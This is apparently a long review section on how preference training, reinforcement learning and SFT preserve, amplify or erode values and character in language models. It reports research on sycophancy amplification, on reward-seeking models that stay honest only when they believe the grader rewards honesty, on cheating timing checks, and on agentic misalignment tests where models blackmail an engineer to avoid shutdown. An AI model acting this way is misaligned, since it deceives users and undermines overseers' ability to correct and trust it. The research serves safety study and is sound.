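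Bhatia and colleagues suspected that standard preference data moves values so little because the two answers in a pair usually express the same values. They measured how much the answers differ with the "value gap", which is the distance between the two answers' probabilities of supporting, opposing or being neutral on a topic. The gap reaches its maximum of 1.41 when one answer certainly supports the topic and the other certainly opposes it. If the probabilities are 80% neutral and 20% supportive for one answer, and 70% neutral and 30% supportive for the other, the gap is 0.14. Most pairs in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF had a very small gap and differed mainly in length, tone or style.

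To test the idea, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with large gaps between the chosen and rejected answers. For each of 9,453 prompts related to the 11 topics, they had another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write one answer in favor of the topic and one against it. One version of the dataset used the supportive answer as the chosen one, and the other used the opposing answer. Averaging their results over all 11 topics gives the following shifts toward the stance the training favored.

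| Model and SFT data | PPO, support | PPO, oppose | DPO, support | DPO, oppose | SimPO, support | SimPO, oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 3B, WildChat | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Qwen-3 4B, WildChat | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3 3B, Alpaca | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In summary, the researchers claim that PPO largely preserves the values from SFT, that DPO strongly amplifies a stance the model already leans toward but only partly instills one it doesn't lean toward, and that SimPO has modest effects. Each claim fits some of the models better than others.

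PPO preserved the stances of the models trained on WildChat. But it moved the Alpaca model further toward opposition than DPO did, by as much as 0.54 on economic and social policy. (The published shifts for Qwen-3 with Alpaca are identical to Llama's in every digit, probably because of a copying error, so that row may belong to either model.) PPO trains a model only on answers the model itself writes, and the Alpaca model may have written more opposing answers for PPO to reinforce. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama model trained on WildChat supported climate action in at least 40% of its answers, and PPO hardly changed that share in either direction.

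The claim about DPO fits Qwen well. It also fits Llama on immigration, where support rose by 0.53 in one version and opposition rose by 0.46 in the other. But DPO raised Llama's opposition to abortion by 0.90 and to the death penalty by 0.81, almost completely reversing a neutral default. SimPO had a different asymmetry, which its average doesn't show. It raised Llama's support for abortion by 0.43 but never raised opposition to any topic by more than 0.04.

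The training settings may explain much of the difference between methods. DPO used a learning rate 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, so it would probably have changed the models more even if the methods were otherwise equivalent.

The value gap also explains DPO's results better than PPO's or SimPO's. For Llama, DPO raised support for climate action by 0.01 on UltraFeedback, where the gaps are small, and by 0.44 on pairs constructed to promote it, as the value-gap account predicts. PPO raised support by 0.20 on UltraFeedback but only 0.05 on the constructed pairs, and SimPO raised it by 0.27 and 0.24. UltraFeedback has over six times as many pairs, which may explain some of its effect under PPO and SimPO. Still, a dataset with small gaps evidently can shift a model's stance.

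The stance labels are also imperfect. When DPO trained Llama to oppose racism, its measured support for racism rose by 0.18. GPT-4o may have labeled some answers as supporting racism when they supported action against it.

The paper says that a smaller $\beta$ in DPO holds the model closer to the reference model, which could mislead a developer. Usually, a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference, as in the paper's own account of PPO and in software guides such as Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* and *dpo trainer*. This follows from the DPO loss. For the chosen answer to have a 90% chance of winning under the model's implied reward, $\beta$ times the gap between the two answers' scores must reach 2.2. The gap must therefore reach 22 nats at $\beta = 0.1$ but only 4.4 at $\beta = 0.5$, so the smaller $\beta$ allows much more drift.

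### How much opposing data it takes

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, measured what it takes to undo a value taught by SFT. They used multiple-choice survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers. They trained eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B by SFT, raising the share of Democratic answers from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. Among the copies' answers that matched either party, the share matching Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%. They then trained each copy further on a new mixture.

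A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture brought every copy close to an even split, whatever it had learned before. DPO on a balanced mixture barely changed the copies. It brought an extreme copy back to the middle only when a clear majority of pairs favored the other party.

Both results follow from the losses. SFT imitates the mixture it sees, so balanced data produces a balanced model. For DPO, suppose a question has two possible answers and a share $q$ of the pairs prefers answer A. The loss is then lowest when

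$$\frac{\pi_\theta(A)}{\pi_\theta(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the pairs are evenly divided, the last factor is 1 and the model keeps its old odds, however lopsided. At $\beta = 0.1$, a model that gives answer A 10% of the time would give it half the time if 55% of the pairs favored A. For a model that gives A 1% of the time, 61% of the pairs would have to favor A to get the same result.

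In some runs that included GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's own answers to each question, no mixture could restore an even split. GRPO cannot reward the other party's answer if the model never gives it.

Liu and colleagues also found signs that a reversed value can be recovered. They took models with three stages of training and briefly fine-tuned each one toward the party it did not currently favor. Models that had leaned Democratic since their first SFT switched sides on 28% of the questions where they had sided with Democrats. Models that had started Republican and then turned Democratic switched on 83%. With only two stages of training, the difference was much smaller, 26% against 37%. Later training may therefore cover up what SFT taught without fully removing it. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) reports something similar in models trained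 to be sycophantic. SFT changed how they represented the answers, and later reinforcement learning changed which answers they preferred without restoring the original representations.

### Gemini with and without its later training

The experiments so far used small models and public datasets. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, studied two commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The team applied SFT on Gemini's own data to versions that had only been pretrained, then compared them with the released versions, which had also been through reinforcement learning and any other later stages.

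The tests covered several kinds of conduct:

- In written dilemmas, the team measured how often a model made the wrong choice and how often it seemed to realize that it was being tested.
- On safety, they counted refusals of harmless requests that look harmful, and unsafe answers to harmful ones.
- In a programming task, a model had to speed up an algorithm, and a judge checked whether it cheated the timing script.
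- On 50,000 anonymized prompts from real users, automated judges looked for a range of unwanted behaviors.

The SFT-only and released models were "remarkably similar" across these tests. The team had not expected this, and concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT together. They warned against applying the result to other model families and noted that it might not hold for future versions of Gemini.

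The comparison has other limitations. The team thinks many of the behaviors flagged in users' prompts were false alarms, and false alarms at the same rate in both models would make them look more alike than they are. Similar final scores could also hide changes that canceled out along the way. The comparison doesn't isolate preference optimization from the other later stages, and it doesn't follow a trait deliberately written into the demonstrations, as Anthropic's tests of persistence through reinforcement learning do.

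### What demonstrations inherit from the models that wrote them

When SFT causes a model's bad habit, deleting the examples that show the habit often fails to remove it. A follow-up from Google DeepMind examines why, using three habits of Gemini 3 Flash after SFT: expressing distress when a user keeps saying it is wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario.

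The team took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, changing only who wrote the answers. The model still doubted the date and blackmailed when trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it largely stopped doing both when trained on the answers from Olmo's own SFT data. When Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1 wrote the answers, Gemini's habits tended to match that model's. Distress, however, fell with the new prompts regardless of who wrote the answers, so it seems to depend on something in Gemini's usual SFT prompts.

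The team then looked for the examples responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the answers mentioned a date. When the team used Gemini's answers for those prompts and Olmo's for the rest, the model doubted the date. When they used Olmo's answers for those prompts and Gemini's for the rest, it didn't. But when they deleted those prompts and kept Gemini's other answers, the model still doubted the date. The team found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that led to role-play. Gemini's answers to 89 prompts, less than 1% of the data, were enough to increase blackmail.

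The remaining answers may contain milder forms of the habit that a filter misses. Or the model may infer from them what kind of assistant it is meant to be, and fill in the missing behavior to match. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. A developer who finds bad examples should replace the answers with good ones instead of deleting the prompts, because the model can learn from the good answers what to do in that situation.

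These results complicate the claim that SFT sets a model's values. A model that writes demonstrations can pass on what it learned from its own preference training. For example, the WildChat conversations came from GPT-3.5, which had been through RLHF, and models that imitated them picked up its refusals. In a controlled test, Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B teacher models opposite leanings on party, education or religion, then had them answer 5,000 questions each from a common-sense test, a general knowledge exam and a set of school mathematics problems. Smaller models trained only on those answers picked up their teacher's leaning in every combination tested. Some teachers had balanced SFT data and got their leaning from DPO, so a value can pass from preference pairs to one model, and then to another through answers to mathematics problems.

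The leanings passed between models from different families. Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from unrelated data that another model wrote, is thought to require both models to start from the same weights. It therefore probably doesn't explain these results or the Gemini results, where the teacher and student also started from different weights.

SFT-only and released models may also look so similar partly because of inheritance. If the demonstrations come from a model that has already been through similar preference training, applying that training again changes little. The later stages might do much more to undo what demonstrations taught if those demonstrations were written from scratch to express a new character.

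### How preference training amplifies sycophancy

Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, is the best-documented case of preference training pushing conduct in one direction. Shapira and colleagues show how this can happen even when most of what raters reward is good. Suppose a user states a false belief and the SFT model agrees with it in a share $p$ of its answers. Let $m_1$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over those that correct the user. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, the share of agreeing answers becomes

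$$p^* = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Agreement therefore becomes more common whenever $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. If every agreeing answer earns 0.5 more reward than every correction, a model that agreed 20% of the time will agree 29% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 65% at $\beta = 0.25$. A model that started at 1% would reach only 7% at the smaller $\beta$. When rewards vary within each group, strong optimization gives most weight to the highest-scoring answers, so a few corrections with unusually high rewards can make agreement less common instead.

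The lead in reward comes from the raters' choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Pairs in which both answers agree, or both correct, say nothing about which kind is better. For the mixed pairs, Shapira and colleagues define a bias statistic

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}\right],$$

where $y_1$ is an agreeing answer, $y_0$ is a correction and $P$ is the chance that a rater prefers the first. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly, $B(x)$ equals the average lead in reward of agreeing answers over corrections.

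This average can differ in sign from a simple count of wins. Suppose nine-tenths of the agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the rest win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but the answers that almost always lose pull $B(x)$ down to about −0.09, so gentle training would make agreement slightly rarer.

The researchers tested how often real reward models favor agreement, using questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that were factually accurate, then scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. This share was similar for reward models ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

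The reward models therefore scored correction higher than agreement on most questions, but large margins in favor of agreement on the rest could still make a model more sycophantic overall. The researchers tested the prediction by sampling several answers from an SFT model and keeping the one with the highest reward. Larger samples made the selected answers more sycophantic on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. After PPO, the same SFT model was more sycophantic across the full set of questions.

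Style may explain part of the measured leads, because the instructions that produced agreement also produced an encouraging tone, and the researchers didn't control for tone or length. Some of the questions are also poor tests, such as one about the model's favorite color that suggests blue.

One proposed remedy subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The penalty is the smallest that keeps agreement from rising above its level in the SFT model. If the reward for agreeing always exceeds the reward for correcting by the same amount, the penalty equals that amount. Earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman found that penalizing agreement reduced sycophancy when a reward model selected the best of several answers. Nobody has tested whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves the other benefits of preference training. The method also needs a reliable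 detector of agreement, and a model under training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

The researchers also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the same person writes a prompt and judges the answers, because that person may hold the mistaken belief expressed in the prompt. A developer could reduce this risk by having someone else judge the answers.

### Which way the differences point

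The value gap and the bias statistic both compare the two answers in a pair, but only the bias statistic measures which stance is favored. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 pairs differ in stance, and all 50 favor agreeing with the user. The average value gap is only 0.07, even though the preference for agreement is consistent across those pairs. In another dataset, every pair might contain a supportive answer and an opposing one, with each side chosen half the time. The average gap is then 1.41, the maximum, but neither side is favored overall.

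This distinction accounts for much of the apparent disagreement. The constructed pairs in *Value Drifts* had large differences that all favored the same side, and DPO changed the models' values substantially. Liu and colleagues' balanced pairs also had large differences, but these canceled out, and DPO left the models' values almost unchanged. The differences in UltraFeedback are small, but if they consistently favor answering over refusing, they could have caused the steady loss of neutral answers. When every pair favors one side, a model may also lose its ability to take the other side on request, as Dierking and colleagues found.

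The relevant difference may not be visible in the preference pairs. DPO made Olmo-3-7B more likely to give in to users even though none of the pairs showed a model giving in, so a developer who read every pair and checked its stance would have found nothing wrong.

A more reliable check is to write answers to the same prompts with and without an intended trait, then compare their average rewards. DPO has no separate reward model, so the equivalent check is to do a short training run and then test the model for the trait. Values learned from demonstrations will probably last if the chosen and rejected answers don't differ in them, or differ equally often in both directions. If the chosen answers consistently favor one direction, even slightly, the model's values are likely to shift that way.

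## Keeping an intended character through later training stages

Developers can also use preference training to deliberately give a model a particular character. Lambert recounts that Anthropic did this with Claude 3. The model wrote questions relevant to a trait, answered them, and ranked its answers by how well they matched the trait. Anthropic hasn't published the full method, so outsiders have had to study it through an open version.

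### Installing a character with preference pairs

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave eleven personas, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and a deliberately malicious one, to each of three small open models that their developers had already post-trained. For each persona, the researchers wrote a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. Under one of these statements, the humorous persona jokes about its own imperfections.

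A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, then answered a set of prompts with the constitution in its instructions, while the small model answered the same prompts without it. DPO used the larger model's answers as chosen and the small model's as rejected. The two answers in such a pair can express very different values, and the chosen one always fits the persona better.

The last stage was SFT on text that the small model wrote after DPO. The model answered ten prompts about itself a thousand times each, including a request for a long encyclopedia-style biography, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. These transcripts added details that the constitution didn't contain. One Llama model with a relaxed persona wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

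Maiya and colleagues tested how well the personas persisted by training a classifier to tell which of the eleven had produced an answer. They then gave the models 500 prompts with added instructions to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. Models given a persona only through a system prompt often went back to a generic helpful manner. Activation steering, which adds a direction to a model's internal activations as it writes, preserved the personas well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. The fine-tuned models kept their personas best on average.

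In another test, the original model answered the user's first question in its usual way, and the fine-tuned model had to continue when the user said "Tell me more". The table gives the classifier's F1 score on the second answer, where 1 is perfect and guessing among eleven personas would score about 0.09.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
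| After DPO and SFT | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

DPO doesn't inherently erode character, since it produced much of the new character in this experiment. But the experiment also shows that DPO and a little SFT can easily replace an existing character. Long post-training had given each of the three models its own manner. To compare them, the researchers had each model choose between pairs of traits to adopt, and a judge inferred the choice from its answers. Training on the loving persona removed much of what distinguished the models, raising the average correlation between their rankings of about 150 traits from 0.44 to 0.87.

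The new characters might be just as easy to replace. The robustness tests used prompts, not further training, so they don't show how a later round of preference optimization for general helpfulness would affect the characters.

Maiya and colleagues report no notable loss of ability except with the malicious persona, but in their own results Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell by about seven points, several times the margin of error, with both of the benevolent personas they tested. Its score on a common-sense test rose by more than ten points. *Side Effects of Character Training* also found that most character-trained models take on the intended values, though with unintended changes in other values.

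The personas are much weaker outside chat. In a 2026 replication, the released models used software tools to work through a task that ended with sending an email. The classifier's F1 score was 0.86 to 0.94 on ordinary chat answers but only 0.29 to 0.55 on the emails. With DPO alone, the email scores were 0.18 to 0.26, so the SFT stage helped here too.

Some of this drop may come from the classifier, which was trained only on chat answers. Emails are also an odd test of a persona, because a sarcastic assistant has good reason not to be sarcastic when writing for someone else. A similar drop in honesty would be far more serious.

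### Early gains that lasted through reinforcement learning

Researchers can directly test whether a character persists by training it into a model, continuing training on something else, and measuring the character along the way. Anthropic's researchers ran such a test in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026).

Their main concern was agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent does something seriously unethical to reach its goal or avoid replacement. In one fictional scenario, it can blackmail the engineer who is about to shut it down. The researchers prepared four snapshots of a model in the class of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest line:

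- The baseline had only SFT on general chat and agent data, mostly ordinary uses such as mathematics and coding.
- One snapshot had midtraining on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it intends, and then the same general SFT.
- One had that midtraining and then high-quality demonstrations of avoiding harm.
- One had that midtraining and then demonstrations in which the model answers questions about its values.

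All four then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless conduct. During the run, the researchers tested them on agentic misalignment, on the constitution, and in an automated audit of general conduct. The baseline also improved, but the advantage from midtraining and better demonstrations lasted throughout.

The rewards in this run served the same goal as the earlier training, because Kutasov and colleagues had picked the environments most likely to reduce misalignment. So the result shows that training for good conduct doesn't erase a head start in good conduct. A reward model that prefers confident answers, or a coding task that a model can pass by cheating, would be a harder test. The researchers don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit such tasks.

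They also found that the reasons given in a demonstration mattered more than the action it showed. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of tests that offered it an unethical way to reach a goal. SFT on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant's answers also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. In the most efficient data, users asked for advice about their own dilemmas. Three million tokens of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of the temptation scenarios, and the resulting model did better in the broader audit.

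A simpler experiment partly supports the emphasis on reasons. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small Qwen model to put its final answers to mathematics problems in a box. The habit carried over to only 10% of other questions. When each training answer began with a statement that the model always puts its final answer in a box, the habit carried over to 95%. With an irrelevant sentence in the same place, it still carried over to 63%, which the researchers can't explain. Some of the benefit of stating reasons may therefore depend little on their content.

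### When the rewards have nothing to do with character

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a less encouraging result. The researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 fictional documents about AIs that behave well. They trained a second version on documents about AIs that behave badly, and left this stage out for a third. All three then had SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

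Afterward, the three models still ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions close in content to the documents, but their average scores on agent tasks were about the same. In chat, the two models trained on the documents behaved at least as well as the third, even the one trained on documents about misbehaving AIs. The researchers suggest that the documents mainly made the topic of alignment more prominent to the model.

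This result gives little support to the argument in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the source of the documents, that tendencies learned early may be hard to overwrite. It doesn't clearly show erosion either, because the documents may never have affected conduct in agent tasks, in which case reinforcement learning had nothing to remove. The experiment also differs from Anthropic's in that its documents described AIs in general rather than one intended character, and no demonstrations of such a character followed.

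Theory suggests that checkable rewards should be fairly gentle on character. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) points out that a verifier scores only the final answer, so the ideal solution with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whatever its manner. A manner becomes rarer only if it leads to fewer correct answers. Suppose the model is right with probability $c_1$ when it answers in character and $c_0$ when it doesn't. Training then multiplies the odds of an in-character answer by

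$$\frac{1-c_1+c_1e^{1/\beta}}{1-c_0+c_0e^{1/\beta}}.$$

This factor always lies between 1 and $c_1/c_0$, however weak the penalty. If the model is right 60% of the time in character and 80% of the time out of character, its odds of staying in character fall by at most a quarter. A model that was in character 90% of the time would still be in character at least 87% of the time.

A learned reward has no such limit. If out-of-character answers earned 0.5 more reward at $\beta = 0.1$, the same model would end up in character only 6% of the time. This helps explain why a small but consistent bias among raters can do more damage than a long training run on mathematics problems.

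The limit depends on the KL penalty, which many developers drop. The limit also doesn't protect a habit that usually leads to wrong answers. *PRIOR* (2026) reports such a case, in which demonstrations taught models when to call software tools and reinforcement learning then rewarded only the outcome. Habits that didn't match what the tasks needed were less likely to survive. *PerMix-RLVR* also describes a model that was less convincing playing a kindergartener after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

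### A few examples that favor something else

Midtraining looks much more fragile when later data contradict it. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. The dispatcher can either follow a charter of egalitarian rules about whose turn it is or maximize profit by picking the cheapest crews. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents describing one kind of dispatcher or the other.

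After general SFT, the models learned the task from 8,192 demonstrations in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. The researchers then tested the models on cases where the two led to different choices. In a second version, they replaced 164 of the demonstrations (2%) with ones that favored the opposite motive.

| Motive in the midtraining documents | Follows it after consistent demonstrations | Follows it after 2% conflicting demonstrations |
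|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

The effect is less strange than the 2% figure suggests, because only those demonstrations distinguished between the two motives, and all of them favored the same one. In the other 98%, both motives led to the same answer, so the model couldn't learn from those examples which motive to follow. Preference pairs that differ in some value can affect a model in the same way. If a developer's demonstrations often showed the intended character prevailing over a tempting alternative, 164 contrary examples would probably matter less.

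However, conflicting evidence can weaken a motive even when the two sides are balanced. When a tenth of the demonstrations favored the charter and another tenth favored profit, both midtrained motives became weaker.

The damage appeared in the models' choices but not in conversation. The model that followed the charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% of the time showed about equal knowledge of its rules, and were about equally likely to state a preference for rules over profit. But as the charter's crew became more expensive, the model with conflicting demonstrations followed the charter less often, while the other hardly changed.

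Rules that the demonstrations left out also transferred poorly. In one experiment, the demonstrations covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. Midtraining raised GLM's adherence to the other two from 19% to 53%, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the midtraining documents described those two clauses without showing anyone applying them.

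Replacing SFT with reinforcement learning weakened the charter's influence further, even though the task still never favored profit over the charter. In a Gemma 4 model, midtraining raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when SFT taught the task, but by only 8 when reinforcement learning taught it without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheaper crew anyway. A plausible reason is that finding the lowest price takes a simple comparison, while applying the charter takes several steps. Attempts to follow the charter would then go wrong more often and earn less reward, as in the formula for checkable rewards.

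Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, and their invented world is far simpler than the situations in which character matters. None of their later training used preference optimization. The researchers also expect leading developers to have better midtraining methods than the public ones copied for the study.

### Ordinary data can wear a trait away

Later training can weaken a trait even when the new data don't contradict it. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama 3.1 8B model midtrained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They used SFT to train some copies on 5,000 examples, either from Dolly, a general instruction dataset with human-written answers, or from a coding dataset. They trained other copies with reinforcement learning on 1,500 general or coding prompts. Another language model then scored the copies'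 answers to 30 questions in English.

| Later training | Compassion score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| SFT on general helpfulness data | 35.7% |
| SFT on coding data | 65.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on general prompts | 15.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on coding prompts | 30.3% |

The reinforcement learning results are the most relevant to preference optimization, because both runs used reward models trained on human preferences. They both lowered the score considerably, using less than a third as many examples as SFT. Coding data were therefore harmless only in SFT. The two runs used different reward models, so the difference between their results may reflect the rewards as much as the prompts.

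Loss of compassion probably explains only part of the drop after SFT on Dolly. Dolly contains errors and many poor answers, and the model's score on control questions also fell, from 56% to 22%. A model that learns to write less also has fewer chances to raise ethical concerns. In one example, the Dolly model gave a rancher brief practical advice on culling wild horses, while the coding model wrote a longer answer that mentioned humane alternatives.

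Seawell and colleagues also claim that helpfulness data harmed moral reasoning more generally, but their results are inconsistent. On the same 67 English questions, the coding model scored 25.5 points higher than the Dolly model in one evaluation and only 2.8 points higher in another. The result on compassion is more dependable because it also appeared in other languages, but it still comes from one small model and one unusual trait.

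A wash-out test is a more controlled way to study the same problem. The developer installs a behavior, continues training on unrelated data, and measures how much of the behavior remains. De la Fuente and Conmy applied this test to models from *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), which had used midtraining and SFT to teach Qwen3-32B a calm attitude toward its own replacement. The combination had cut the model's rate of agentic misalignment from 54% to 7%.

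The wash-out test compared a model trained with SFT alone to one that had midtraining before SFT. Both then trained on ordinary instructions with answers in Qwen's own style. At the worst point, the SFT-only model had lost 88% of its improvement and the midtrained model 39%. If the original training had cut misconduct from 50% to 10%, for instance, misconduct would rise back to about 45% in the SFT-only model and 26% in the midtrained one. Midtraining made the behavior more durable, though each model's results come from a single run.

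The unrelated data may not have been neutral, because the answers apparently came from Qwen before the alignment training, so the test trained each model to imitate an earlier version of itself. Data from another source might erase the behavior more slowly. The models' scores on difficult science questions recovered during the same training, so a developer who tracked only abilities would have thought the training was going well.

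### Good conduct that depends on the grader

A model can also keep behaving well while its reasons change. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses "reward-seeking" to mean that a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model acts like an honest one as long as the grader rewards honesty, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

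The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed by training two copies of it on invented articles and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. A model that follows its developers would be more honest in the first case, and a reward-seeking model would be more honest in the second.

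They applied this method to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives a fuller account, including how often the model broke its promise.

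| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more than the early one's on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. If the researchers had tested only models that believed this, the late checkpoint would have looked more honest than the early one. On neutral questions of coding style, later checkpoints also increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers, while their response to other authorities changed little.

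These checkpoints aren't finished products, the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others, and the rewards in the run weren't learned from preferences. But the result reveals a weakness in many tests of whether character persists. A model may show the intended character because it infers that tests reward it, and drop the character when it infers that something else earns the reward.

### Making later training agree with the character

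A developer's best protection is to make later rewards favor the intended character, or at least not oppose it. Kutasov and colleagues saw gains last under rewards that were consistent with the earlier training. They also found that a preference model's rewards can conflict with a character without anyone intending it. Selecting demonstrations for the temptation scenarios with Anthropic's own preference model gave worse results than selecting them with a language model judge that checked for misconduct. They believe the preference model was poor at recognizing good conduct in such situations. A developer who compares the rewards for answers with and without a trait should therefore include agent tasks as well as chat.

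For fixed datasets, the charter experiment suggests finding examples where the intended character conflicts with another aim, as when accuracy conflicts with reassurance, and counting how often each prevails. These examples may be a tiny part of the data. A random sample of a hundred examples would contain about two of the conflicting demonstrations that reversed the dispatcher's behavior, and a reviewer could easily mistake them for noise. Where the conflicts are few, adding clear examples in which the character prevails may take less work than finding every bad one.

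Keeping character data in later stages also helps. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) took an otherwise standard reinforcement learning run at OpenAI and mixed in a small share of conversations that test traits such as honesty and openness to correction. On 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and of cheating on tasks, the model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training. Training on traits only in health conversations also improved conduct in other fields.

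The model with trait data was harder to push into harmful behavior with prompts but still followed helpful instructions about its role. It was also more resistant to later fine-tuning on bad medical advice. The second comparison is weaker because the other model had no reinforcement learning, and ordinary reinforcement learning might have given some of the same protection.

De la Fuente and Conmy found that answers in the model's own style preserved both its abilities and its new behavior when included in alignment training from the start. Adding them afterward restored the abilities but eroded the behavior. Replay and weight averaging, which can protect abilities from a later stage, might protect character too, but replay would have to include examples of the character, because general text alone could help erode it.

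Character data should also cover the settings in which people will use the model. Kutasov and colleagues trace much of Claude 4's agentic misalignment to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat. When they added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the same harmful requests, the model's behavior in agent scenarios improved faster, even though it never needed the tools. This change is easy to make and might also help the model keep its persona in emails.

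### Checking conduct between stages

Asking a model about its values is a poor way to test whether they have survived later training. In the charter experiment, the models stated nearly the same views, but their choices differed by 77 percentage points. Anthropic saw a milder form of this problem, in which models gave different answers about their own beliefs than about Claude's. A test should therefore give the model a choice where acting on its values has a drawback, such as a more expensive crew, an unfinished task or an annoyed user, and score what it does.

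Developers also need to keep the tests out of training, because they learn little from a test the model has trained on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on scenarios much like the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. For important traits, developers can use Højmark and colleagues' method to check whether a model still behaves well when its beliefs about what the grader wants change. Højmark and colleagues recommend applying it to checkpoints during training as well as to the finished model.

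Long conversations need separate tests, because a single question and answer can miss gradual drift. Lambert describes research in which Llama 3.3 70B gradually drifted from its usual assistant manner while talking with a simulated user in distress, and ended up encouraging the user's isolation and suicidal thoughts. The researchers tracked the drift through the model's internal activations, using the difference between its average activity as an assistant and in other roles. Similar measures exist for single traits such as sycophancy. A developer could compute them for every checkpoint with little effort, but would have to confirm that they still match the model's behavior, since training can change what the activations mean.

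Measuring the model after every stage lets a developer find the cause of a change. If hedging disappears between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, the developer can look for the cause in the preference pairs. If it disappears during reinforcement learning, the reward may be the cause. Comparing only the first and last models wouldn't show which stage removed the hedging.

Such comparisons need more questions than some of these studies used. If a model shows a trait in half of its answers, a test with 30 independent questions has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so a fall of 10 points could easily be chance. With 400 questions, the standard error is 2.5 points. Using the same questions at every checkpoint reduces the noise further. Repeating the training takes much more compute, but a small wash-out run on a copy of the model can reveal signs of erosion before the developer commits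 to a full stage.
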